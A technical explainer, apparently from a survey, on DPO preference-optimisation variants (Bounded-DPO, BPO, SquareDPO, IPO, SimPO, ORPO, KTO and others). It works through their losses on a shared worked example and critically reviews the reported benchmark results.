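Filtering left about 155,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Each model trained on its own set for two epochs with β = 0.5. Liu and colleagues do not report results for other thresholds, and a judge that scores more generously would need a higher minimum. Someone adopting these values should first read a sample of pairs just above and below each threshold, then compare the filtered data with a random subset of the same size and task mix.

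## Balancing the push on chosen and rejected responses

Even with cleaner pairs, DPO can lower its loss by making the rejected response less likely while the chosen one also becomes less likely. The gradient shrinks as the margin between them grows, so there is little left to raise the chosen response's probability again. Several variants therefore change the loss so that the upward push on the chosen response can differ from the downward push on the rejected one.

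Below, $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and the push on a response is the number that multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. In plain DPO, both pushes have size $\beta w$. The worked example had $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of −5 and −25, implicit rewards of −0.5 and −2.5, and a weight $w$ of 0.12, so each push is 0.012.

### Adding an SFT term

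The simplest remedy is to keep imitating the chosen response during preference training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

The extra term raises the push on the chosen response from $\beta w$ to $\beta w + \lambda$ and leaves the push on the rejected one unchanged. Because $\lambda$ is constant, the added push does not shrink as the margin grows.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) used this loss for mathematical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over several rounds of training. Without the SFT term, the log-probability of chosen solutions fell during training, especially when the model had already been fine-tuned on them. SFT on the chosen solutions alone reached only 65.2%, and it raised the probability of rejected solutions almost to that of the chosen ones.

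λ is hard to choose. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that DPO's own push cannot exceed β. With the common settings β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the SFT term is therefore at least ten times as strong, and more than 80 times as strong in the worked example. In an extreme test, they trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. The SFT term drove the probability of chosen responses towards 100%, and the policy moved far from the reference model.

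*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five values from 0.01 to 0.5 and got its highest AlpacaEval 2 score with a much smaller weight, 0.03. The two recommendations may not be on the same scale, because some code sums the SFT term over tokens and some averages it. At λ = 0.5, the weighted SFT term was about as large as the initial DPO loss of 0.69, so the unweighted term must have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too small for a sum over a long response. Averaging over a 200-token response divides the extra push by 200, so λ = 0.5 adds 0.0025 instead of 0.5. Anyone copying a value of λ should first check whether the code sums or averages.

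An SFT term is not always necessary. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a DPO variant improved its model even though chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. The paper still added an SFT term as a precaution against rapid changes in the model's output.

### DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. Its loss subtracts a penalty of strength $k$ from the margin:

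$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_c - \hat r_r - k\max(0, -\hat r_c)\big)$$

When $\hat r_c$ is positive, the loss is plain DPO. When it is negative, the push on the chosen response is $1+k$ times the push on the rejected one. With $k = 2$, the penalty in the worked example is 1, which lowers the margin from 2 to 1 and raises the gradient weight from 0.12 to 0.27. The penalty therefore increases both pushes, to 0.081 on the chosen response and 0.027 on the rejected one.

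Cho and colleagues object that lowering the rejected response's probability can still minimise the loss on its own. The penalty is finite as long as the chosen response has any probability, so a large enough fall in the rejected reward outweighs it. In a toy experiment with four possible responses per prompt, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen responses from losing probability but barely raised the probability of one of them, and responses outside the pair gained probability instead. They also argue that the penalty matters only when the chosen response's probability is close to zero, but they base this on a plot in which the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 40%. Real responses are far less likely, and the penalty depends on the log-ratio, where small changes per token can add up to a strongly negative value.

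*Cal-DPO* (2024) instead gives each response a target. If the true rewards were $R_c$ and $R_r$, the log-ratios should equal $R_c/\beta$ and $R_r/\beta$, so the method adds the squared errors to the preference loss:

$$\big(\rho_\theta(y_c) - R_c/\beta\big)^2 + \big(\rho_\theta(y_r) - R_r/\beta\big)^2$$

Preference labels do not contain true rewards, so Cal-DPO uses fixed values in their place. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 and β = 0.1, the target log-ratios are +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. In the worked example, the chosen log-ratio is 10 below its target and the rejected one is 20 below, so Cal-DPO would push both responses up, the rejected one twice as hard. This limits excessive suppression, but fixed targets treat a slight preference the same as a strong one. The targets are also partly arbitrary, since preferences determine only the difference between two rewards.

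### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues' own method limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected response. Bounded-DPO replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = m\,\pi_\theta + (1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

where $m$ lies between 0 and 1. Even if the policy's probability falls to zero, the mixture keeps a share $1-m$ of the reference model's. The loss can be rewritten as

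$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_c - \beta\log\big(m\,e^{\rho_\theta(y_r)} + 1 - m\big)\Big)$$

With $m = 0.5$ and β = 0.1, suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.069 to the margin, so any further increase has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response. In the worked example, the margin is −0.43 instead of 2, the push on the chosen response is 0.061, and the push on the rejected one is practically zero.

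In Bounded-DPO, the push on the rejected response starts at half the push on the chosen one and fades quickly. It falls below 1% of the push on the chosen response by the time the rejected response's log-ratio reaches −5. A long response reaches that point after small changes per token, so for most of training Bounded-DPO may behave much like SFT on the chosen responses with a weight near β/2.

Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-m$ of its original probability, which is half when $m = 0.5$. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair and assumes that the loss falls at every step. The worked example would violate the bound, but it doesn't meet this assumption because its loss of 0.93 is above the starting value of 0.69. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss for some pairs rises, so the bound is not guaranteed for individual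 chosen responses.

The table shows their results for models from the Qwen2.5 family. The IFEval score combines strict and lenient versions of the instruction-following test.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

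Bounded-DPO came first in each column, but each figure comes from a single training run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 73% has a sampling error of about two points, which is more than Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO on the larger model.

### Balanced Preference Optimization

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, attribute displacement to a difference in difficulty. Making a rejected response less likely only requires shifting probability to any other tokens, whereas making a chosen one more likely requires raising particular tokens. Balanced Preference Optimization (BPO) therefore replaces the margin with whichever of the two tasks has made less progress:

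$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\min(\hat r_c,\; -\alpha\,\hat r_r)\big)$$

The setting α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the worked example gives min(−0.5, 2.5) = −0.5. The loss is 0.974, compared with 0.127 under DPO, and the gradient weight is 0.62, compared with 0.12. Only the smaller quantity affects the loss, so this step updates only the chosen response, with a push of 0.062. If the chosen and rejected rewards were 3 and −1, the minimum would be 1 and the step would update only the rejected response.

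A step on the rejected response can still lower the chosen response's reward, because both responses depend on the same model parameters. But if the chosen reward becomes the smaller quantity, the next step on that pair pushes it back up. BPO therefore corrects displacement after it occurs, without a separate penalty.

Sun and colleagues write that a larger α puts more emphasis on improving chosen responses, which matches the formula. They also write that a smaller α reduces the penalty on rejected responses, but this is true only of the size of each update to the rejected response, which α multiplies. A smaller α also makes $-\alpha\hat r_r$ the minimum more often, so more of the updates go to the rejected response. The two terms in the minimum are equal when $\hat r_r = -\hat r_c/\alpha$. For a chosen reward of 1, the rejected reward has to fall to −1 when α = 1 and to about −3.3 when α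 = 0.3.

Sun and colleagues got the best performance with α = 0.5 for the logistic loss above and α = 0.3 for another loss. By the formula, these values require the rejected reward to fall two to three times as far as the chosen reward rises, whereas Sun and colleagues conclude that relaxing the constraint on rejected responses helps.

BPO's theorem also gives a weaker guarantee than it appears to. It states that the chosen response's probability is at least $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times its original value, where γ is a margin that BPO has reached. The proof assumes that the minimum of the two quantities is at least γ, which directly implies that the chosen reward is at least γ. It does not prove that training reaches any positive γ. In the worked example, γ is −0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the chosen response keeps at least 1/150 of its original probability.

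In the BPO experiments, the chosen rewards stayed positive and kept rising, unlike those of DPO. However, a rising reward is not always good. The chosen responses were correct solutions sampled from the starting model. If that model solves a problem 25% of the time, a policy that produced only its correct solutions, in their original proportions, would make each four times as likely, for an implicit reward of 0.14 at β = 0.1. To raise the average reward further, the policy has to favour the particular solutions in the training data over other correct ones. BPO still pushes the reward higher at this point, because the gradient weight at 0.14 is 0.47.

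Sun and colleagues also say that updating one response per pair halves the computation. The saving is smaller than that, because choosing which response to update requires running the model on both.

### What the BPO experiments found

Sun and colleagues trained on 57,000 mathematical problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent, and the last row gives the average over five benchmarks.

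| Benchmark | No further training | SFT | DPO | Cal-DPO | DPO-Positive | BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| MATH500 | 66.4 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Minerva Math | 13.2 | 30.5 | 39.3 | 24.3 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.4 | 35.6 | 32.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| Average | 35.0 | 44.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 44.9 | 46.7 |

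BPO scores 46.7 on this model, 5.7 points above DPO and 11.7 points above the untrained model, which scores 35.0. The abstract gives the 11.7-point gain in a sentence about outperforming DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the abstract's 10.1-point gain is over DPO, from 18.8 to 28.9.

Part of the 5.7-point gain comes from a second change, the switch from DPO's logistic loss to a hinge loss, which falls linearly to zero at a margin of 1. The score of 46.7 corresponds to BPO with the hinge loss. With the logistic loss, BPO scored 44.5, a gain of 3.5 points, which puts it almost level with SFT and slightly below DPO-Positive. The logistic version might have done somewhat better with α = 0.5, its best value, instead of the 0.3 used throughout this comparison.

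Much of the remaining difference comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The untrained model solved seven of them, while DPO's 6.7% corresponds to two and BPO's 30% to nine. The seven-problem gap between BPO and DPO accounts for 4.7 points of BPO's 5.7-point lead in the average. Over the other four benchmarks, BPO averaged 50.8 and DPO 49.6. On Minerva Math, BPO scored eight points lower than DPO.

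DPO's drop from seven solved problems to two also raises doubts about the baseline. All methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times what Pipano and colleagues describe as standard for DPO in their setting. A high learning rate could hurt plain DPO more than a loss that limits how far it pushes down rejected responses.

Replacing the ordinary margin with the balanced one improved results with all six loss functions tested, by 0.4 to 5.0 points, and BPO beat DPO on all four models. The tables don't show how much results vary across seeds, so the evidence that there is a benefit in this set-up is stronger than the evidence for its size.

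### SquareDPO

Pipano and colleagues' SquareDPO changes how a log-ratio becomes a reward. It replaces the KL penalty in the original objective with another measure of distance, and the derivation then gives a reward of

$$h(\rho) = \beta\,\rho\,e^{-\rho}$$

where plain DPO has $\beta\rho$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(h(\rho_c) - h(\rho_r))$, with $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ the log-ratios of the two responses. Pipano and colleagues describe it as DPO with an adaptive β, because the factor $\beta e^{-\rho}$ grows as a response becomes less likely. The table compares the two rewards at β = 0.01, the value in their experiments.

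| Log-ratio | Reward in DPO | Reward in SquareDPO |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| +1 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| −4 | −0.04 | −2.18 |
| −6 | −0.06 | −24.2 |

If the rejected response's log-ratio falls to −4 and the chosen one stays at 0, the margin is 2.18 and the gradient weight has dropped to 0.10. Plain DPO reaches the same margin only when the log-ratios are 218 apart, so SquareDPO stops pushing much earlier. A chosen response that has become less likely has a steeply negative reward, so if the pair's margin is still small, the loss strongly pushes the response's likelihood back up.

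The loss does little to make the chosen response more likely than it was. Its reward peaks at a log-ratio of 1, where the response is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and declines beyond that. The loss is also steep enough to cause numerical problems, so Pipano and colleagues had to cap the exponent at 50.

Training with SquareDPO, a displacement-resistant loss, gave a steady win rate of about 51% over four epochs on forum-post summaries. It reduced displacement but did not eliminate it. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 4.2% kept losing probability in each of the next three, compared with 99.6% under DPO. With the smaller Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 1.6% for SquareDPO and 36% for DPO.

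The improvement in summaries is less clear. A win rate of 51% against the starting model means that training barely improved them, as one would expect from a loss that stops pushing early. After one epoch, DPO was slightly ahead of SquareDPO on summaries, by 51.8% to 50.8%, and the two scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. SquareDPO did better only when training continued for too long. Pipano and colleagues did not tune its settings, so tuning might improve its results. Their theory shows that a loss derived in this way must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement, but it does not show that meeting the condition is enough.

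### Gating the rejected response

The simplest way to weaken the push on rejected responses is to multiply every rejected reward by the same factor. *DPO-Shift* (2025) takes this approach. Mouiche and Bahi argue that the factor should depend on the pair, since suppression does most damage when the rejected response is already improbable. Their method, Gate-DPO, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_c) - g\,\rho_\theta(y_r)]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

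where $s$ is the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities for the rejected response's tokens. The gradient treats the gate $g$ as a constant. If $s$ is 0.3, the gate is practically 1 and the loss is the same as DPO. If $s$ is 0.05, the gate is 0.08.

With a gate of 0.08, the margin in the worked example falls from 2 to −0.3. The push on the rejected response drops to 0.004, and the push on the chosen one rises to 0.058. The gate directly weakens the push on the rejected response, and it preserves the push on the chosen one by keeping the margin small.

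The table compares the pushes in the worked example. A positive push makes a response more likely, and a negative push makes it less likely.

| Loss | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.012 | −0.012 |
| DPO with summed SFT term, λ = 1 | +1.012 | −0.012 |
| DPO-Positive, k = 2 | +0.081 | −0.027 |
| Cal-DPO, target rewards ±0.5 | about +20 | about +40 |
| Bounded-DPO, m = 0.5 | +0.061 | almost 0 |
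| BPO, α = 1 | +0.062 | 0 |
| Gate-DPO, g = 0.08 | +0.058 | −0.004 |
| SquareDPO | 0 | 0 |

The ratio within a row matters more than the absolute size, because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the gradient's overall scale. SquareDPO has no push left because it would have stopped suppressing the rejected response long before that response's log-ratio reached −25.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several of these losses on Pythia-410M, the small model in which plain DPO had made even unrelated responses much less likely. The figures are changes in log-probability, except for the margin, where they are changes in the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

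| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Cal-DPO with gate | +7.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |

Cal-DPO achieved most of the benefit without a gate. A second version of the gate, based on the response's least likely tokens, raised chosen responses by 1.3, even though it can reduce the rejected term by at most about 56%. A moderate reduction may therefore be enough, and DPO-Shift might have done better with a smaller factor.

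With gating, the chosen responses became more likely than before in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that gating improves answers is weaker. Gated versions won 52% to 69% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts, but on only 30 prompts, and Mouiche and Bahi ran no standard benchmarks.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, also weaken the rejected term, but because the pair has reached a target margin. They trained models that answer questions about images, where chosen and rejected answers often share correct descriptions of the image. In a 14-billion-parameter model, DPO ended with a chosen reward of about +2 and a margin of 27, while ACPO ended with about +10 and 30. On POPE, a test of whether models describe objects that are not in the image, the starting model scored 88.5, DPO 86.9 and ACPO 89.2.

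ACPO's target grows by 0.1 for every token in the two responses, so a pair with 400 tokens has a target of 40, well above the margins that training reached. The mechanism should therefore act mainly on short responses. For longer pairs, the implementation still reduces the rejected reward by at least 5%, much as DPO-Shift does. The training data is private, so the result is hard to reproduce.

### When the chosen responses hold steady and other abilities do not

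All of these losses are based on the assumption that protecting the chosen response protects the model. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) measured what else changed in a run where the chosen responses held steady. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens, plus an SFT term with λ = 0.5, and fixed the analysis plan before running six of the eight seeds.

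The 549 training pairs were about company filings. In 378 of them, the chosen response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened copy without the figures and dates. In the other 171, the chosen response called the correct software tool and the rejected one called a wrong tool. The training adjusted 0.034% of the model's parameters.

By the end of training, the average margin was about 7. The chosen reward had barely moved, so the run passed the usual test for displacement. But more than 96% of the margin came from suppressing rejected responses, and each token in them had become about a million times less likely on average.

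Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each. The model had to copy three details from a passage (extraction), write a structured command for a tool (JSON calls), or answer with one of five category labels (routing). The last column shows the change in the correct answer's log-probability per token.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Correct answer, per token |
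|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| JSON calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −1.47 |

Extraction stayed within Yuan's preset five-point limit for counting a task as unchanged. The result for JSON calls was too uncertain to meet that standard. Routing lost 17 to 45 points, depending on the seed. The SFT term protects only the responses it trains on, and correct answers to other questions became less likely even though the chosen responses did not.

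Routing accuracy had already fallen by 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 steps, at a margin of 0.75. At a margin of about 3, a fifth of the answers were invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Some of these errors later disappeared, so a format check at the end of training would have missed their peak. The share of valid but wrong labels, however, kept growing, from 15% to 26%.

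Strict scoring would have been misleading in the other direction. At the same stage of training, extraction accuracy appeared to drop to 62% because the model wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%.

The study cannot establish that suppressing rejected text caused the routing errors. It had no run without the SFT term, so the term may have prevented worse damage, made no difference, or caused some of the damage. The last possibility is realistic, because most of the chosen responses were about 200 words long and routing requires a single label. A lack of relevant training pairs does not explain the pattern. Extraction and routing were both absent from the preference data, but only routing collapsed, and JSON calls lost accuracy despite having 171 related pairs.

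Yuan's result also does not show how losses that limit suppression would have performed. With the chosen reward near zero and the rejected reward strongly negative, BPO would have updated only the chosen response, and Bounded-DPO would have almost stopped pushing the rejected one down. Separating the possible causes would take at least three more runs on the same pairs: DPO without the SFT term, SFT on the chosen responses alone, and a loss that limits suppression.

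## Bounding the margin, correcting for length and dropping the reference model

Papers that propose a new DPO variant usually compare it with the same few losses from 2023 and 2024: IPO, conservative and robust DPO, length-regularised DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO. These losses deal with margins that grow without limit, wrong labels, a bias towards long answers, or the need for preference pairs and a reference model, rather than protecting the chosen response.

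### IPO: a target for the gap

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the two log-ratios grows, so training always favours a larger margin. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry model. If everyone prefers A to B, the model can fit that preference only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy then never produces B, whatever the value of β. Most pairs have a single label, so nearly every preference looks certain in the data. Even if only 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. In RLHF, the reward model tends to underfit such labels, which keeps the KL penalty effective, but DPO has no separate reward model.

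Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability that a response beats an alternative. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always matters. The loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\rho_\theta(y_c) - \rho_\theta(y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. In the worked example, the log-ratios are −5 and −25, so the gap is 20. DPO would still widen this gap, while IPO would narrow it by making the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely.

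The difference is greatest when preferences are nearly certain. If a pair has many labels and 80% of them favour one response, the best gap is 3 for IPO and 14 for DPO. At 99%, the gaps are 4.9 and 46. The drawback of limiting the gap this way is that IPO gives every pair with a single label the same target, however much better the chosen response is.

IPO limits the gap between the two responses' log-ratios, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that it does not keep each response's probability close to the reference model's. If the target gap is 5, log-ratios of −20 and −25 give a loss of zero, so likelihood displacement remains possible. The target gap is also relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected response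 by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, a policy with zero loss still favours that response.

β is the setting to retune, since lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the target gap from 5 to 50. The right value also depends on response length, because a gap of 5 amounts to 0.25 per token over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 200. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. In those tests, IPO stayed near the reference model under a strong penalty, but DPO did not.

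### Allowing for wrong labels

A squared loss is not the only way to keep the KL penalty effective. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that soft labels achieve the same with DPO's usual loss. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong and mixes in the loss for the reversed label. Writing $m$ for the margin and $\ell(m)$ for $-\log\sigma(m)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

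This lowers the gradient weight from $w$ to $w - \varepsilon$, so the gradient is zero when the implied probability that the chosen response is preferred is $1 - \varepsilon$.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased, because averaging it over random label flips does not give the DPO loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss instead:

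$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Robust DPO's loss, averaged over the label noise, equals the clean loss. Wrong labels cancel part of the effect of correct ones, so robust DPO compensates by enlarging every update, raising the gradient weight from $w$ to $w + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table compares the losses at β = 0.1.

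| Loss | Gap at which the push stops | Effect at a gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Widens it, weight 0.12 |
| IPO | 5 | Narrows it |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 22 | Widens it, weight 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 | 14 | Narrows it, weight −0.08 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | None | Widens it, weight 0.24 |

The two corrections for noise therefore have opposite effects. Conservative DPO limits the margin but learns less from correct labels. With robust DPO at ε = 0.1, the weight never falls below 0.125, even on a mislabelled pair. Across many similar pairs the mistakes average out, but a large model can memorise individual pairs, and the loss then does not stop it from learning the mislabelled ones. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees also assume a known flip rate that is the same for every pair. Under these guarantees, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much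 data as DPO on clean labels, which is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

In a 2024 test of robust DPO, GPT-2 large learned to write positive film reviews from pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. Robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean data. On the noisy data, plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Conservative DPO also did worse than plain DPO on Anthropic's dialogues.

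Both methods need a value for ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues tune by cross-validation. *ROPO* (2024) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, but these include ambiguous pairs as well as mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for disagreement over close pairs, so setting ε to one of these estimates would count some of that disagreement twice.

### Length-regularised DPO

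A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same increase per token raises the implicit reward of a longer response more. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 4 for a 400-token response and about 2 for a 200-token one. When the chosen responses in a dataset also tend to be longer, DPO can widen many margins just by favouring length.

Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO), which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts α for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The usual derivation then gives

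$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_c - \hat r_r + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that α is 0.01 and the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200. The extra term is 1, which lowers the initial gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.27. If the lengths are the other way round, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* gives an equivalent description, in which R-DPO is plain DPO with a reference model tilted against long responses.

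The penalty applies even to prompts that need a long answer. The value of α has to suit the length differences in the data, since at α = 0.01 a chosen response 1,000 tokens longer than the rejected one has almost no effect on training.

### SimPO: average log-probability without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, correct for length by averaging over tokens, and they remove the reference model as well:

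$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Both the per-token average and the target margin γ had appeared in earlier losses. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the average in RRHF and a margin in SLiC-HF.

Meng and colleagues mainly argue that DPO trains a quantity that is not used in generation. A model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. This average is also an approximation, because sampling one token at a time does not involve comparing the averages of whole answers.

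Averaging matters more without a reference model. Long responses have lower total log-probabilities, so with plain sums the model would have to inflate the probabilities of long chosen responses to rank them first. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, their models wrote longer but worse answers.

Unlike IPO, SimPO keeps increasing the chosen response's lead after it reaches the target. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target is a lead of γ/β = 0.5 in average log-probability, which makes the chosen response's tokens about 1.6 times as likely as the rejected one's. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes the push as lasting until the lead reaches γ/β, whether or not the chosen response is factually correct. By the formula, the push continues past that point, with a gradient weight of 0.73 when the two averages are equal, 0.5 at the target and 0.05 at a lead of 2.

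Removing the reference model saves memory and computation, although storing its log-probabilities before training already saves much of that memory. The loss also no longer ties the policy to its starting point, but Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed close to it anyway. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models, none of which is part of the loss. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) adds that SimPO controls neither response's probability directly, so the chosen one can still become less likely. The paper's alternative restrains both probabilities while reaching similar margins.

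SimPO needs a new β, a value for γ and a careful choice of learning rate. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, which puts the target lead (γ/β) between 0.2 and 0.75. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, for a target of 5. To reach that target, the chosen response's tokens would have to be on average about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's, so the gradient weight hardly shrinks during training. SimPO's poor scores for small models in that study may therefore be weak evidence of how the method performs at its intended settings.

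The original results also depend on the DPO baseline. Meng and colleagues' largest gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was with Mistral-7B, where SimPO had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% and DPO had 15.1%. With nearly the same set-up in 2026, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* reported 27.3% for SimPO and 22.6% for DPO. SimPO was still ahead, but DPO's win rate was 7.5 points higher than in the original results, which is more than SimPO's original lead of 6.4 points.

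### ORPO: one stage instead of two

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024, drops both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Let $p$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_c - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\right)$$

The first term is SFT on the chosen response. The second compares the odds of the two responses. If $p_c$ is 0.4 and $p_r$ is 0.3, the odds are 0.67 and 0.43. λ weights the preference term. In some code this weight is named β, although it does not have the role that β has in DPO.

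Merging the stages makes training simpler but seems to lower quality. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with the stages merged and with them separate. The original ORPO, which merges them, had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training on the odds-ratio term alone raised the win rate to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the SFT term in this second stage lowered it to 13.4%. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that the odds-ratio term already pushes the model towards the chosen response, which may make the extra SFT term redundant.

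They also multiplied the log-odds by a β like DPO's. Tuning it added another 3.5 points in a related set-up. ORPO is therefore better used as a second stage with its own β, even though that gives up its main convenience, single-stage training.

The same study offers some evidence that a reference model helps. When the SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO. The reason is unclear, because the reference model in those runs was barely trained.

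### KTO: single labels instead of pairs

A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer, so this feedback does not come in pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns from such labels. According to *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), it maximises the utility of outputs instead of the likelihood of preferences. The utility function comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For a response with implicit reward $\hat r$, the loss is

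$$\begin{aligned}
\text{desirable:}\quad & w_+\big(1-\sigma(\hat r - z)\big)\\
\text{undesirable:}\quad & w_-\big(1-\sigma(z - \hat r)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The reference point $z$ estimates the average implicit reward of the policy's own samples, which equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. KTO therefore still needs a reference model.

The push is strongest when $\hat r$ equals $z$ and weakens as $\hat r$ moves away from $z$ in either direction. With $z = 0$ and equal weights of 1, the push in the worked example is 0.024 on the chosen response and 0.007 on the rejected one, compared with 0.012 on each under DPO. A desirable response with an implicit reward of −5 would receive almost no push. This limits the damage if its label is wrong, but if the label is right, KTO learns little from an example the model gets badly wrong.

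KTO also does not directly compare two answers to the same prompt. In DPO, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels within each pair. KTO compares every response with a shared reference point, so differences between prompts can look like differences in quality. The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ need tuning as well as β. If users click thumbs-up nine times as often as thumbs-down, equal weights would let the desirable examples dominate.

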